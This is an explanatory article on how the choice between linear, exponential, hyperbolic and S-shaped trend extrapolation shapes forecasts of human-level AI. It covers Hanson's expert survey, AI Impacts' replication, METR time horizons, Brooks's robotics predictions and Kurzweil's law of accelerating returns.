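# Linear and Exponential Extrapolation in Forecasts of Transformative AI

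## Linear and exponential extrapolation

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. Forecasters use it to estimate when artificial intelligence will match human abilities, and their estimates depend heavily on the curve they pick. Suppose AI has come a small part of the way to human level over the last few decades. A forecaster who expects the same amount of progress every decade will predict that human-level AI is centuries away. Another, who expects progress to grow exponentially, as computing power has, may conclude from the same record that it is only years away.

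Both answers have proponents. The economist Robin Hanson estimated two to four centuries by assuming steady progress. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a 2026 update. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The two forecasts are based on evidence from different years and are for different milestones, so the shape of the curve explains only part of the gap.

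### The milestones

Human-level AI means, roughly, AI that can do every cognitive task a human can. Forecasts of when it will arrive vary a good deal with the exact definition. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) defines transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter this definition picture something far too small, partly because it sounds similar to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution." He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial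 revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is still vague. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) objected that even if AI outperformed people in a wide range of jobs, it would be far from obvious what would make the resulting change comparable. One solution is to set a numerical threshold. A report for Open Philanthropy quotes Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that drives growth in gross world product, the output of the world economy, to about 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Forecasters need a threshold like this to estimate by extrapolation when a trend will reach it.

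### Four curves

In the formulas below, y is the quantity, y₀ is its level today and t is the number of years from now.

**Linear growth** adds the same amount each year:

y = y₀ + at

If someone puts 100 dollars in a drawer every month, their savings grow linearly. The percentage growth rate falls because each 100 dollars is a smaller share of the total than the last.

**Exponential growth** multiplies the quantity by the same factor each year:

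y = y₀ · e^(rt)

Here e is about 2.718 and r is the growth rate. Money at compound interest grows this way, and *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. If growth is given as a yearly percentage g, then r = ln(1 + g), so at 10 per cent a year r is about 0.095 and the doubling time is about 7.3 years. The world economy currently doubles every 20 to 30 years. Open Philanthropy calculates that it would double every two to three years if it grew by 30 per cent a year.

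**Hyperbolic growth** has a percentage rate that itself rises with the quantity:

y = C / (t* − t)

C is a constant and t* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. An example is a population in which more people produce more inventions, and the inventions let the population grow faster. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes ten years, the following ones take five, two and a half, and so on, and the infinite series takes twenty years in total. No real population becomes infinite. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions* (2025) predicts that the human population will stop following the curve once t* is about one human lifetime away.

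**An S-curve** starts out nearly exponential and flattens towards a ceiling L. The usual version is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + (L/y₀ − 1) · e^(−kt))

A rumour spreads through a school in this way. At first, everyone who has heard it can easily find people who haven't, but towards the end almost everyone has heard it. The formula follows from the rule that y grows at a rate of k · y · (1 − y/L). While y is tiny compared with the ceiling L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is approximately exponential at rate k. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where y is half of L, and slows from there.

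The last three curves are closely related. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) writes exponential and logistic growth as a single formula, in which the exponential is the case where the ceiling is arbitrarily high. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* points out that if the ceiling rises faster than the quantity below it, growth can instead reach infinity at a finite date. So a forecaster who chooses among these three curves is mostly claiming that there is no ceiling worth worrying about, that the ceiling is fixed, or that growth keeps pushing it up.

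### How long until the threshold

Call the threshold Y. For linear growth, set y₀ + at equal to Y and solve for t:

t = (Y − y₀) / a

That is the remaining distance divided by the yearly gain. For exponential growth, set y₀ · e^(rt) equal to Y, divide by y₀ and take logarithms:

t = ln(Y / y₀) / r

Under exponential growth, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings remaining, log₂(Y / y₀). It therefore depends on the ratio of the threshold Y to the present level y₀, whereas the wait under linear growth depends on the difference between them.

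Suppose a quantity is at 1 per cent of its target and gained that 1 per cent in the last ten years. If growth is linear, it gains 0.1 percentage points a year and needs another 990 years to cover the remaining 99 points. If growth is exponential, it has to become 100 times as large, which takes fewer than seven doublings (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64).

"1 per cent in ten years" does not determine how long those doublings take. An exponential curve never starts from zero, so the forecaster also needs to know the quantity's level ten years ago. Starting levels of 0.01 per cent and 0.1 per cent would both round to "about 1 per cent in ten years", but they give different forecasts. If the quantity started at 0.01 per cent, it has grown a hundredfold in ten years, doubling every year and a half, and the next hundredfold takes another ten years. If it started at 0.1 per cent, it has grown only tenfold, and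 the target is twenty years away. Even a doubling time of ten years gives a wait of 66 years, far less than the 990 years given by linear extrapolation.

The two formulas also differ in how sensitive they are to errors in the threshold. If the threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the linear wait in this example rises from 990 years to 9,990, while the exponential wait grows by 3.3 doubling times. An exponential forecast can therefore be close even when the threshold is badly misjudged, but only if the growth continues, which is a large assumption. An S-curve never reaches a threshold above its ceiling, while a hyperbolic curve reaches every threshold before t*.

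### Ten per cent of the way

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, illustrated the problem in 2021 with an investment. One dollar that grows at 10 per cent a year takes about 241 years to become 10 billion dollars. It is ten per cent of the way there after about 217 years if progress is measured in dollars, but after about 24 years if progress is measured in time.

The natural answer is when it reaches 1 billion dollars, which happens after about 217 years. The remaining 9 billion dollars take only another 24. An investor who waited for the first billion and then multiplied the elapsed time by ten would predict a total of 2,174 years, about nine times the actual total.

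Xu instead measures progress in powers of ten. Ten billion dollars is ten factors of ten above one dollar, so the investment is ten per cent of the way when it holds 10 dollars. It reaches that amount after about 24 years, and multiplying that time by ten gives about 241 years, which is correct. The growth is the same in both calculations, but this one measures progress by the logarithm of dollars rather than by dollars.

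The logarithm works here because compound interest raises it by the same amount every year. Nobody can look up the equivalent rule for AI progress. An expert who judges that a field is ten per cent of the way to human-level ability must be using some unit of progress, usually without saying which, and a forecast based on that judgement depends on the unit.

### Logarithmic scales

A logarithmic chart builds Xu's alternative into its axis, where equal distances represent equal factors. The step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth appears as a curve that flattens, hyperbolic growth curves upwards, and an S-curve is straight for a while before it levels off.

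This makes the phrase "linear extrapolation" ambiguous, because a straight line on a logarithmic chart is an exponential forecast. Tsai and colleagues, for example, class Sevilla and Riedel's forecast of quantum computing as linear regression. Sevilla and Riedel fitted straight lines to logarithms, so their extrapolation is exponential in the sense that matters for AI timelines.

The best-known logarithmic chart in AI comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It shows the time horizon of successive AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with 50 per cent probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. The points lie near a rising straight line, and *Thoughts by a non economist on AI and economics* calls the chart remarkable mainly because of its vertical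 axis. Because that axis is logarithmic, the straight line means that the horizon doubles after each fixed period, rather than growing by a few minutes each year.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether equal steps on that axis stand for equal amounts of progress, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Their curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This suggests that the logarithm of human time measures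 difficulty reasonably well for most of these tasks but poorly for some. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth of the horizons, and their statistical model does not use release dates.

### Why early data fit several curves

Early measurements are often not enough to tell which curve is right. The table shows four quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow by 10 per cent a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

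| Years from now | Linear | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.32 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 148 | none (infinite in year 10) |

After two years the highest value is only 4 per cent above the lowest, and an ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. After five years the hyperbolic curve stands out, but the S-curve and the exponential still differ by less than 2 per cent. By year fifty they differ by a factor of fifteen. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) states the general rule that exponential growth is approximately linear early on, and that logistic growth is close to exponential while the quantity is far below its ceiling.

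More early data may not help, because they carry plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about whatever will eventually slow the growth. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs a family of S-curves that grow at the full exponential rate up to half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Below that point, curves with quite different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many perfect measurements could not distinguish them. In principle, three perfect measurements determine a logistic curve completely, but only if the forecaster already knows that the process is logistic, and real measurements contain noise.

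*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to the time horizons that METR had fitted with an exponential. The S-curve levels off in the near future, while METR's curve keeps climbing.

Tsai and colleagues note that the success of an extrapolation depends on a suitable curve, but their review of 25 forecasting studies does not identify one shape that usually works best. The studies used S-curves sixteen times, exponential laws nine times and linear regression nine times, and different methods did best on different technologies. In one comparison across 25 technologies, a model of sudden steps separated by flat periods had the lowest errors, below those of all the smooth curves.

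Sandberg and colleagues recommend using outside knowledge of what drives the growth. They tested this on simulated data by taking five noisy measurements from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeating the exercise 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew that rate beforehand. The improvement is modest because the standard deviation also rose, from 0.14 to 0.19. They warn that a single attempt is far less certain than an average over 500, which matters for AI because forecasters have only one history to work from.

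## How forecasts of centuries are reached

The best-known forecast of centuries began at a 2012 conference of specialists in the use of probability in AI. Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, was most impressed by a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated about 27 per cent of its sentences true, and about 8 per cent as describing something salient in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson called this impressive for such a hard problem, then asked how far AI had come in twenty years compared with how far it still had to go.

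He guessed that, in the areas he knew best, AI had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked the same question of specialists he met at talks, workshops and private events. Each answer is a fractional-progress estimate, an expert's judgement of what share of the distance to human level a field has covered in a given time.

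Hanson asked about each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. He wanted to avoid the bias that can arise when people look back, pick out the areas where AI did well, and call those the field.

The table combines his notes with the list in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. The last column is simple arithmetic, counting from the year of each answer.

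| Year | Respondent | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Acceleration | Years left at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | Over 1,980 |
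| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Yes | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slowing | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer | 380 |
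| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Only in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer | 0 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | In the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Only in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

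The computer scientist Peter Norvig also replied, in 2014, but his answer doesn't fit the table. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go.

### From shares to centuries

If a field covers a share f of the distance in n years and keeps to that rate, the whole distance takes n/f years. Since n of those years have already passed:

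years left = n/f − n

At a constant rate, Mitchell's estimate of 5 per cent progress in 20 years implies a total of 20/0.05 = 400 years, with 380 remaining. Shanahan's estimate of 10 per cent implies 200 years, with 180 remaining. In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his book of the same name, Hanson took 5 to 10 per cent as the typical answer and arrived at two to four centuries.

Because the formula divides by the share, small differences between small shares produce large differences in the forecast. An expert who answers 5 per cent rather than 10 moves the forecast from 180 years to 380, and one who answers 1 per cent rather than 2 moves it from 980 to 1,980. People naturally give round numbers when asked a casual question, and this rounding can move the date by centuries.

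In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Hanson forecast that AI would take two to four centuries if people built it by gradually accumulating better software. With brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed model of a human brain, he expected it to take "a century or so."

Hanson later put his median at roughly 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. The 2150 date covers both routes, and he thought emulations slightly more likely than language models to arrive first, so it is closer to his earlier "century or so" than to his estimate of two to four centuries. He does not withdraw the 2012 estimate in any of these later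 statements, though they all predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

### Why ask veterans

AI researchers asked directly for a date tend to say forty or fifty years, but Robin Hanson thinks their judgement of past progress deserves more trust. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he bases this on construal-level theory, the psychological theory that people think about distant, abstract things in simple and confident terms, and notice the messy details only when a thing is close and specific. Asking when AI will arrive prompts the first kind of thinking, whereas someone who has worked on the same problems for twenty years knows exactly which of them remain unsolved.

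He also pointed to an inconsistency in the direct forecasts. Researchers expected it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to become able to do almost everything. He argued that if computers could do everything more cheaply, the two dates should be close together.

His own survey has inconsistencies too. Faltings and Kautz both said that constraint satisfaction, the search for values that meet a set of conditions, had passed human level. Rossi said that constraint reasoning, a closely related field, had come 10 per cent of the way to human level. On language, Cardie's 20 per cent implies a wait of 80 years and Kautz's 10 per cent implies 180. The experts may have had different tasks in mind, which would explain the disagreement but would also mean that they were not all estimating the same distance to human level.

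Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, listed possible reasons why estimates of past progress imply much later dates than direct forecasts do. One was that Hanson, who asked people in conversation and got answers that agreed with his own, may somehow have prompted them to agree. Another was that one or both questions are too difficult for the answers to mean anything. She recommended a larger survey to find out.

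### Steady progress

Hanson projects the past rate forward because he takes what forecasters call the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases have turned out rather than from the details of the present one. He came to this view partly through a mistake he made in 1983, when, as a physics student, he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, concluded that machines would soon outthink people, and left for Silicon Valley to work on them. Hanson now says that such demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that each time many people thought human-level AI was near. He concludes that people are bad at judging how far AI has to go, because our minds feel simpler to us than they are.

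A second reason, which he argued in the AI Impacts interview, is that progress in most fields comes from many small improvements and a few larger ones. Citations follow this pattern in every academic field, and the most cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of the total. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives also rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat top players at the board game Go, departed from a smooth trend, but argued that it was not unusual given how uneven progress in computing had been over the previous seventy years.

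Whether human-level AI depends on one breakthrough or many small steps affects the chance of getting it soon as well as the expected wait. Suppose the expected wait is 200 years. If AI depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance of getting it next year is about half a per cent. If it depends on thousands of small steps, the wait might be 10 per cent longer or shorter than expected, and the chance next year is close to zero. Hanson thinks AI is much nearer the second case.

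He added that past experience is a guide only while the field remains in a "similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. The survey gives some reason to doubt that the regime stayed similar. Only nine respondents said whether progress was changing speed, and four of them, all answering in 2014 or later, thought it was speeding up. Kelley, Kautz and Legault placed the acceleration in the previous few years, so it began between about 2011 and 2013, and an average over twenty years mostly measures progress before then.

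The period over which progress is averaged can make a large difference to a linear forecast. Suppose a field covered 5 per cent of the distance to its goal in twenty years, but 3 of those 5 percentage points came in the last five years. It would need another 380 years at its twenty-year average pace, but only about 158 at its recent pace of 0.6 points a year.

If the pace keeps increasing, the wait shrinks further. Suppose a field makes twice as much progress in each twenty-year period as in the one before. If it covers 5 per cent of the distance in the first period, it reaches 15 per cent by the end of the second, 35 by the third and 75 by the fourth. It reaches 100 per cent about 66 years after the expert gave the estimate. Grace suggested that some respondents might expect this sort of growth and still report no acceleration, because they regard steady exponential growth as normal. In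 that case, an answer of "no acceleration" wouldn't support a linear forecast. The method also doesn't account for how quickly computing power grew over the first twenty years.

### Many fields or a few

Hanson's forecast of human-level AI depends on most fields reaching human level, because he thinks success at one task is weak evidence of success at others. He told AI Impacts that minds are smart because they contain a great many tools, most of them useful only for particular things, as is true of what people learn at school or what companies know. In the 1960s, he recalled, people by contrast thought that a machine able to play chess could surely do anything.

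AI Impacts made this premise precise in its own analysis by assuming that human-level AI (HLAI) arrives when the median field reaches human level. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives two ways this assumption could fail. A few fields might reach human level much sooner and produce something that people would already call general AI. Or general AI might need a field that does not exist yet, in which case even the median date would be too early.

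### The larger survey

AI Impacts ran a bigger test with data from its 2016 survey, in which it asked machine learning researchers which area they had worked in longest, for how many years, and how much of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. It then applied Hanson's division to 107 answers, excluding those that put a field at or past human level, and counted the remaining years from 2020.

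| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

The figure of 372 years is the median of the fifteen answers in Hanson's table, sorted by the wait they imply. It comes from Mitchell's answer, which implies 380 years from 2012, or 372 from 2020. Five of the fifteen answers were exactly 5 per cent, and the median is at the edge of that group. If one of those five experts had said 10 per cent instead, the median would have been the answer of 5 to 10 per cent from the 2012 conference, which implies a wait of 180 to 380 years.

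The full 2016 sample gives a wait about a tenth as long, partly because its respondents were less experienced. Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and he suggested that AI Impacts filter its sample the same way. Doing so raised the median from 36 years to 142. Only eight people remained, too few to support a precise figure, but the 38 respondents with at least ten years' experience also gave a much longer wait than the newcomers.

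Even the eight veterans' figure was less than half of Hanson's. The 2016 survey went only to machine learning researchers, while Hanson's included researchers in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. If machine learning was advancing faster than the rest of AI, its researchers would forecast a shorter wait.

Of the competing explanations for the gap between newcomers and veterans, the one most favourable to short timelines is that most of the progress was recent. Suppose a field covered 5 per cent of the distance in fifteen years and another 10 per cent in the next five. A veteran of all twenty years has seen 15 per cent, and at that average rate the remaining 85 per cent would take 113 more years. A colleague who joined for the last five years has seen the field cover 10 of the 95 points that remained when they arrived, and at that rate the rest would take about 42 years, although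 both have described the same history accurately. In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent of respondents said that progress in their field was accelerating, which fits this explanation.

AI Impacts also allows that less experienced researchers may overrate what they have seen. This is close to Hanson's view that people who know a field less well are more easily impressed by a demonstration. Even if the acceleration was real, it might not last, and the veterans' longer average could then be the better guide. The survey can't settle this because each person answered about their own time in the field. Comparing how newcomers and veterans rated the same five years would have been more informative.

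Another result is a reason not to read too much into any of these figures. Answers from people who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole imply a median of 32 years, compared with 44 years for people who named a narrow field. AI Impacts points out that the estimate for the whole field should be at least as long if human-level machine learning in general requires human-level performance in each part of it.

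The discrepancy Grace had noticed in 2015 disappeared in one comparison. When asked directly for the year by which human-level AI had a 50 per cent chance of existing, the 2016 respondents gave a median of 2056, the same year the division produced. The agreement may be partly luck, since other ways of asking about the date produced less consistent answers. Still, it suggests that the form of the question was not the main reason Hanson's survey implied centuries. His choice of respondents and fields probably mattered more.

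### Three fields since then

Some of the fields in Hanson's table have had a decade or more to show whether the steady rate held.

Language is the clearest case against linear extrapolation. Cardie's estimate of 20 per cent progress in twenty years works out to one percentage point a year, which would put the field about a third of the way to human level in 2026. Kautz's estimate would put it at about 15 per cent. Both figures are hard to reconcile with language models that write fluent prose and working code. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for fifty years, is one of the field's most persistent sceptics, but even his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) acknowledges the models' "successes with language" and describes real progress in coding assistants. He complains that the models produce what sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. When he once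 asked ChatGPT how to do something on an Apple chip, it recommended library calls that did not exist. Counting reliability as part of human-level language would put the field further back than counting fluency alone, but a third of the way still seems too low.

In robotic grasping, by contrast, Dollar's answer of under 1 per cent implies less than 2 per cent by 2026, and he did report acceleration. Brooks writes that the humanoid robots in company videos usually manage only a pinch grasp, and do so painfully slowly. He has seen no demonstration of the things human hands do routinely, such as grasping an object out of sight or handling several small objects at once. He expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, although it may improve markedly.

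In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, an update from mid-2026, Brooks adds that nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot performing even one of the physical tasks of caring for the elderly, such as helping a person out of bed. Brooks is not a neutral judge, since he is grading his own predictions and runs a robotics company that takes a different approach. But he also cites a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report in which leaders of humanoid robot companies themselves tried to lower expectations.

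Husfeldt's field, explanations that humans can understand, is harder to score. Brooks notes that Google's Gemini now gives citations with links so that users can check its claims, but the links don't explain how the model arrived at those claims. Brooks treats building models that can show which data led to which output as still a task for the next decade.

One field progressed much faster than a constant rate predicted, but a constant rate has not obviously failed in another, robotic grasping. A forecast for AI as a whole therefore depends on which fields count. Slow progress in grasping may not delay human-level AI much if the term means doing every cognitive task, but it could cause a long delay if the term also covers physical work.

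The success in language is also some evidence against Hanson's picture of intelligence as a large collection of separate tools. As Brooks recounts, neural networks displaced many other approaches to computer vision, and language models are built from the same kind of network. One general method spread across fields that Hanson's survey treated separately. Hanson said that this sort of change would make past experience irrelevant. However, Brooks's forecast partly supports Hanson's picture, because Brooks expects language models to become useful only when developers surround them with many special mechanisms, most of them not yet invented.

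### Long forecasts without a trend line

Forecasts of a century or more have become rarer. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which looks back at an influential forecast from the start of the decade, describes current discussion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Later dates come mainly from people who expect the current approach to AI to fail. Their argument depends on what today's methods can't do rather than on how quickly the field has moved, as Hanson's does.

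Brooks has given dates as distant as Hanson's without extrapolating a rate. In 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum that machines as intelligent and as conscious as humans were "well over 100 years" away, though the inclusion of consciousness makes this a more demanding milestone than human-level AI. He was also one of eighteen people who gave the author Martin Ford a date for human-level AI. Brooks said 2200, and the average was about 2099. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), he wrote that he wished he had said 2300.

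Brooks argues that human-level AI can't come before self-driving cars, because a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, expected driverless cars to spread onto the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks takes this to mean cars that can drive anywhere a person can, and concludes that human-level AI must be at least that far away, and probably much further.

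Taken at face value, Urmson's estimate for driverless cars gives a lower limit for human-level AI somewhere between 2049 and 2069. The remaining centuries in Brooks's forecast come from his judgement that driving is a very low bar. The lower limit is also weaker than it looks, because Urmson was estimating how long engineers would take to bring driverless cars into general use. If human-level AI arrived earlier by some other route, it could do the driving, and his estimate would no longer apply. Brooks would need a separate reason to think that driving will come first.

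## The argument that technology grows exponentially

Robin Hanson's forecast of two to four centuries assumes that AI keeps advancing at its past rate. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, considers this sort of assumption the most important mistake in technology forecasting. He set out his alternative in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), and expanded it in a book, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). His argument has five steps:

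1. People forecast technology by assuming that progress will continue at today's rate. Kurzweil calls this the "intuitive linear view".
2. The rate of progress is itself growing exponentially, and currently doubles about every ten years.
3. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it, so growth as a whole continues.
4. The twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000.
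5. Human-level AI is one of the things this progress will produce, so it is decades away.

Kurzweil describes a debate in which a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating machines built molecule by molecule were a hundred years off. Kurzweil agreed that building them would take a hundred years of progress at the current rate. But because the rate was doubling every decade, he said, the world would make that much progress in 25 years.

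The same conversion applies to Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries at today's rate of progress. If that rate doubles every ten years, the same amount of progress takes about 39 to 48 years. Someone could therefore accept what Hanson's experts said about how far AI has to go and still expect it to get there within a lifetime.

### Where the 20,000 years come from

If the rate of progress doubles every d years, the progress made over the next T years, counted in years at today's rate, is:

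progress = (d / ln 2) · (2^(T/d) − 1)

With d = 10 and T = 100, the answer is about 14,800 years. Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 matches a simpler count that applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. On this count, the first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. It also reproduces his claim about 25 years, since two and a half decades bring 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress. With continuous growth, that much progress would take about 30 years.

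The choice between these two counts matters much less than the doubling time. The table uses the continuous formula.

| The rate of progress doubles every | Progress in a century, in years at the starting rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 14,800 |
| 15 years | 2,200 |
| 20 years | 890 |
| 30 years | 390 |
| 50 years | 220 |
| Never | 100 |

If the rate doubles every 30 years rather than every ten, the century brings about four centuries of progress instead of 148. A linear forecast would still be badly wrong, but by much less.

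Retellings can easily drop the phrase "at today's rate." The Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of one of his talks, says that the next 90 years will bring changes equivalent to the last 10,000 years. This is a far weaker claim than 10,000 years of progress at today's rate, because progress was so slow for most of that period. If the rate has always doubled every decade, the next ten years alone will bring as much progress as all of history before them.

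Kurzweil uses "Singularity" for a future period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the word to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it approaches infinity. Kurzweil, however, writes that growth rates will stay finite and only look vertical to people living through them.

His own illustration adds to the confusion. He says the world will make twenty years of progress in fourteen years, then another twenty in seven. The historian Michael Bess continues this series in *Appendix L* (Bess) and argues that it quickly becomes absurd. If every interval were half the one before, the series would end after 28 years, in 2028, as hyperbolic growth does. But if the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the series has no end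 date.

### What is doubling

"Progress" is harder to define. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, took it to mean roughly the advance of human knowledge or well-being, and calculated that Kurzweil's figure implies growth of 7 per cent a year. At that rate, humanity would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992. The post concluded that Kurzweil must be wildly wrong.

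Kurzweil could reply that the doubling time was longer in the distant past, since he thinks the acceleration is itself accelerating. Earlier centuries would then count for more. But he also says that the twenty-first century will bring about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, which is what ten doublings of the rate in a century would produce. If the rate also doubled ten times during the twentieth century, the rate in 1900 was about a thousandth of the rate in 2000. The whole nineteenth century, the century of railways, the telegraph and the germ theory of disease, would then amount to at most about five weeks of progress at the rate of 2000. Progress can be defined so that this is true, but it is then unclear why anyone should measure the distance to human-level AI in the same unit.

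Kurzweil's reason for expecting acceleration is more plausible than the number he gives. He argues that people use each generation of tools to build the next, as computer designers do with design software, and that a technology attracts more money as it becomes more useful. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns, and regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which he thinks accelerated for the same reason.

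Kurzweil's essay turns this into a small model of computing. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

In Kurzweil's model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, so its growth is exponential. He then assumes that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise over time. He calls the result "double" exponential growth.

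Kurzweil's argument for exponential growth assumes that computers twice as powerful let people add knowledge twice as fast. Suppose they only let people add it 41 per cent faster, because the remaining discoveries are harder or because people still do much of the work. Knowledge would then grow with the square of time rather than exponentially, and each doubling would take longer than the last. The feedback Kurzweil describes, in which tools help people build better tools, is real, but it doesn't guarantee exponential growth.

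Kurzweil's third premise, about replacement, also comes mainly from computing. He counts five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and argues that each took over as the previous one neared its limits. Each followed its own S-curve, while computing power per dollar kept growing. This describes one long record reasonably well, though the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputes how regularly chips have improved. Past replacements don't ensure that the next one will arrive on time, and Kurzweil's argument requires them to keep arriving for a century.

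### The Human Genome Project

Kurzweil's favourite example of a failed linear forecast is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. It began in 1990 and was due to take fifteen years. Kurzweil told Fortune that after seven years the project was only 1 per cent done and critics called it impossible, but that 1 per cent, doubled every year, passes 100 per cent in another seven. Even a critic of his claims about the brain called it an excellent example in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010).

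Kurzweil's figure of 1 per cent after seven years is probably too low. In October 1998, eight years in, the Human Genome Project had finished about 180 million letters, or 6 per cent of the genome. If the total was doubling every year, it would have been 3 per cent at seven years. Kurzweil has also given a figure of 2 per cent after ten years, which is much less accurate, because scientists announced a working draft of most of the genome in the summer of 2000. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* gives 10 per cent for 1998, which may include unfinished sequence. Unfinished sequence was accumulating in public databases about twice as fast as finished sequence.

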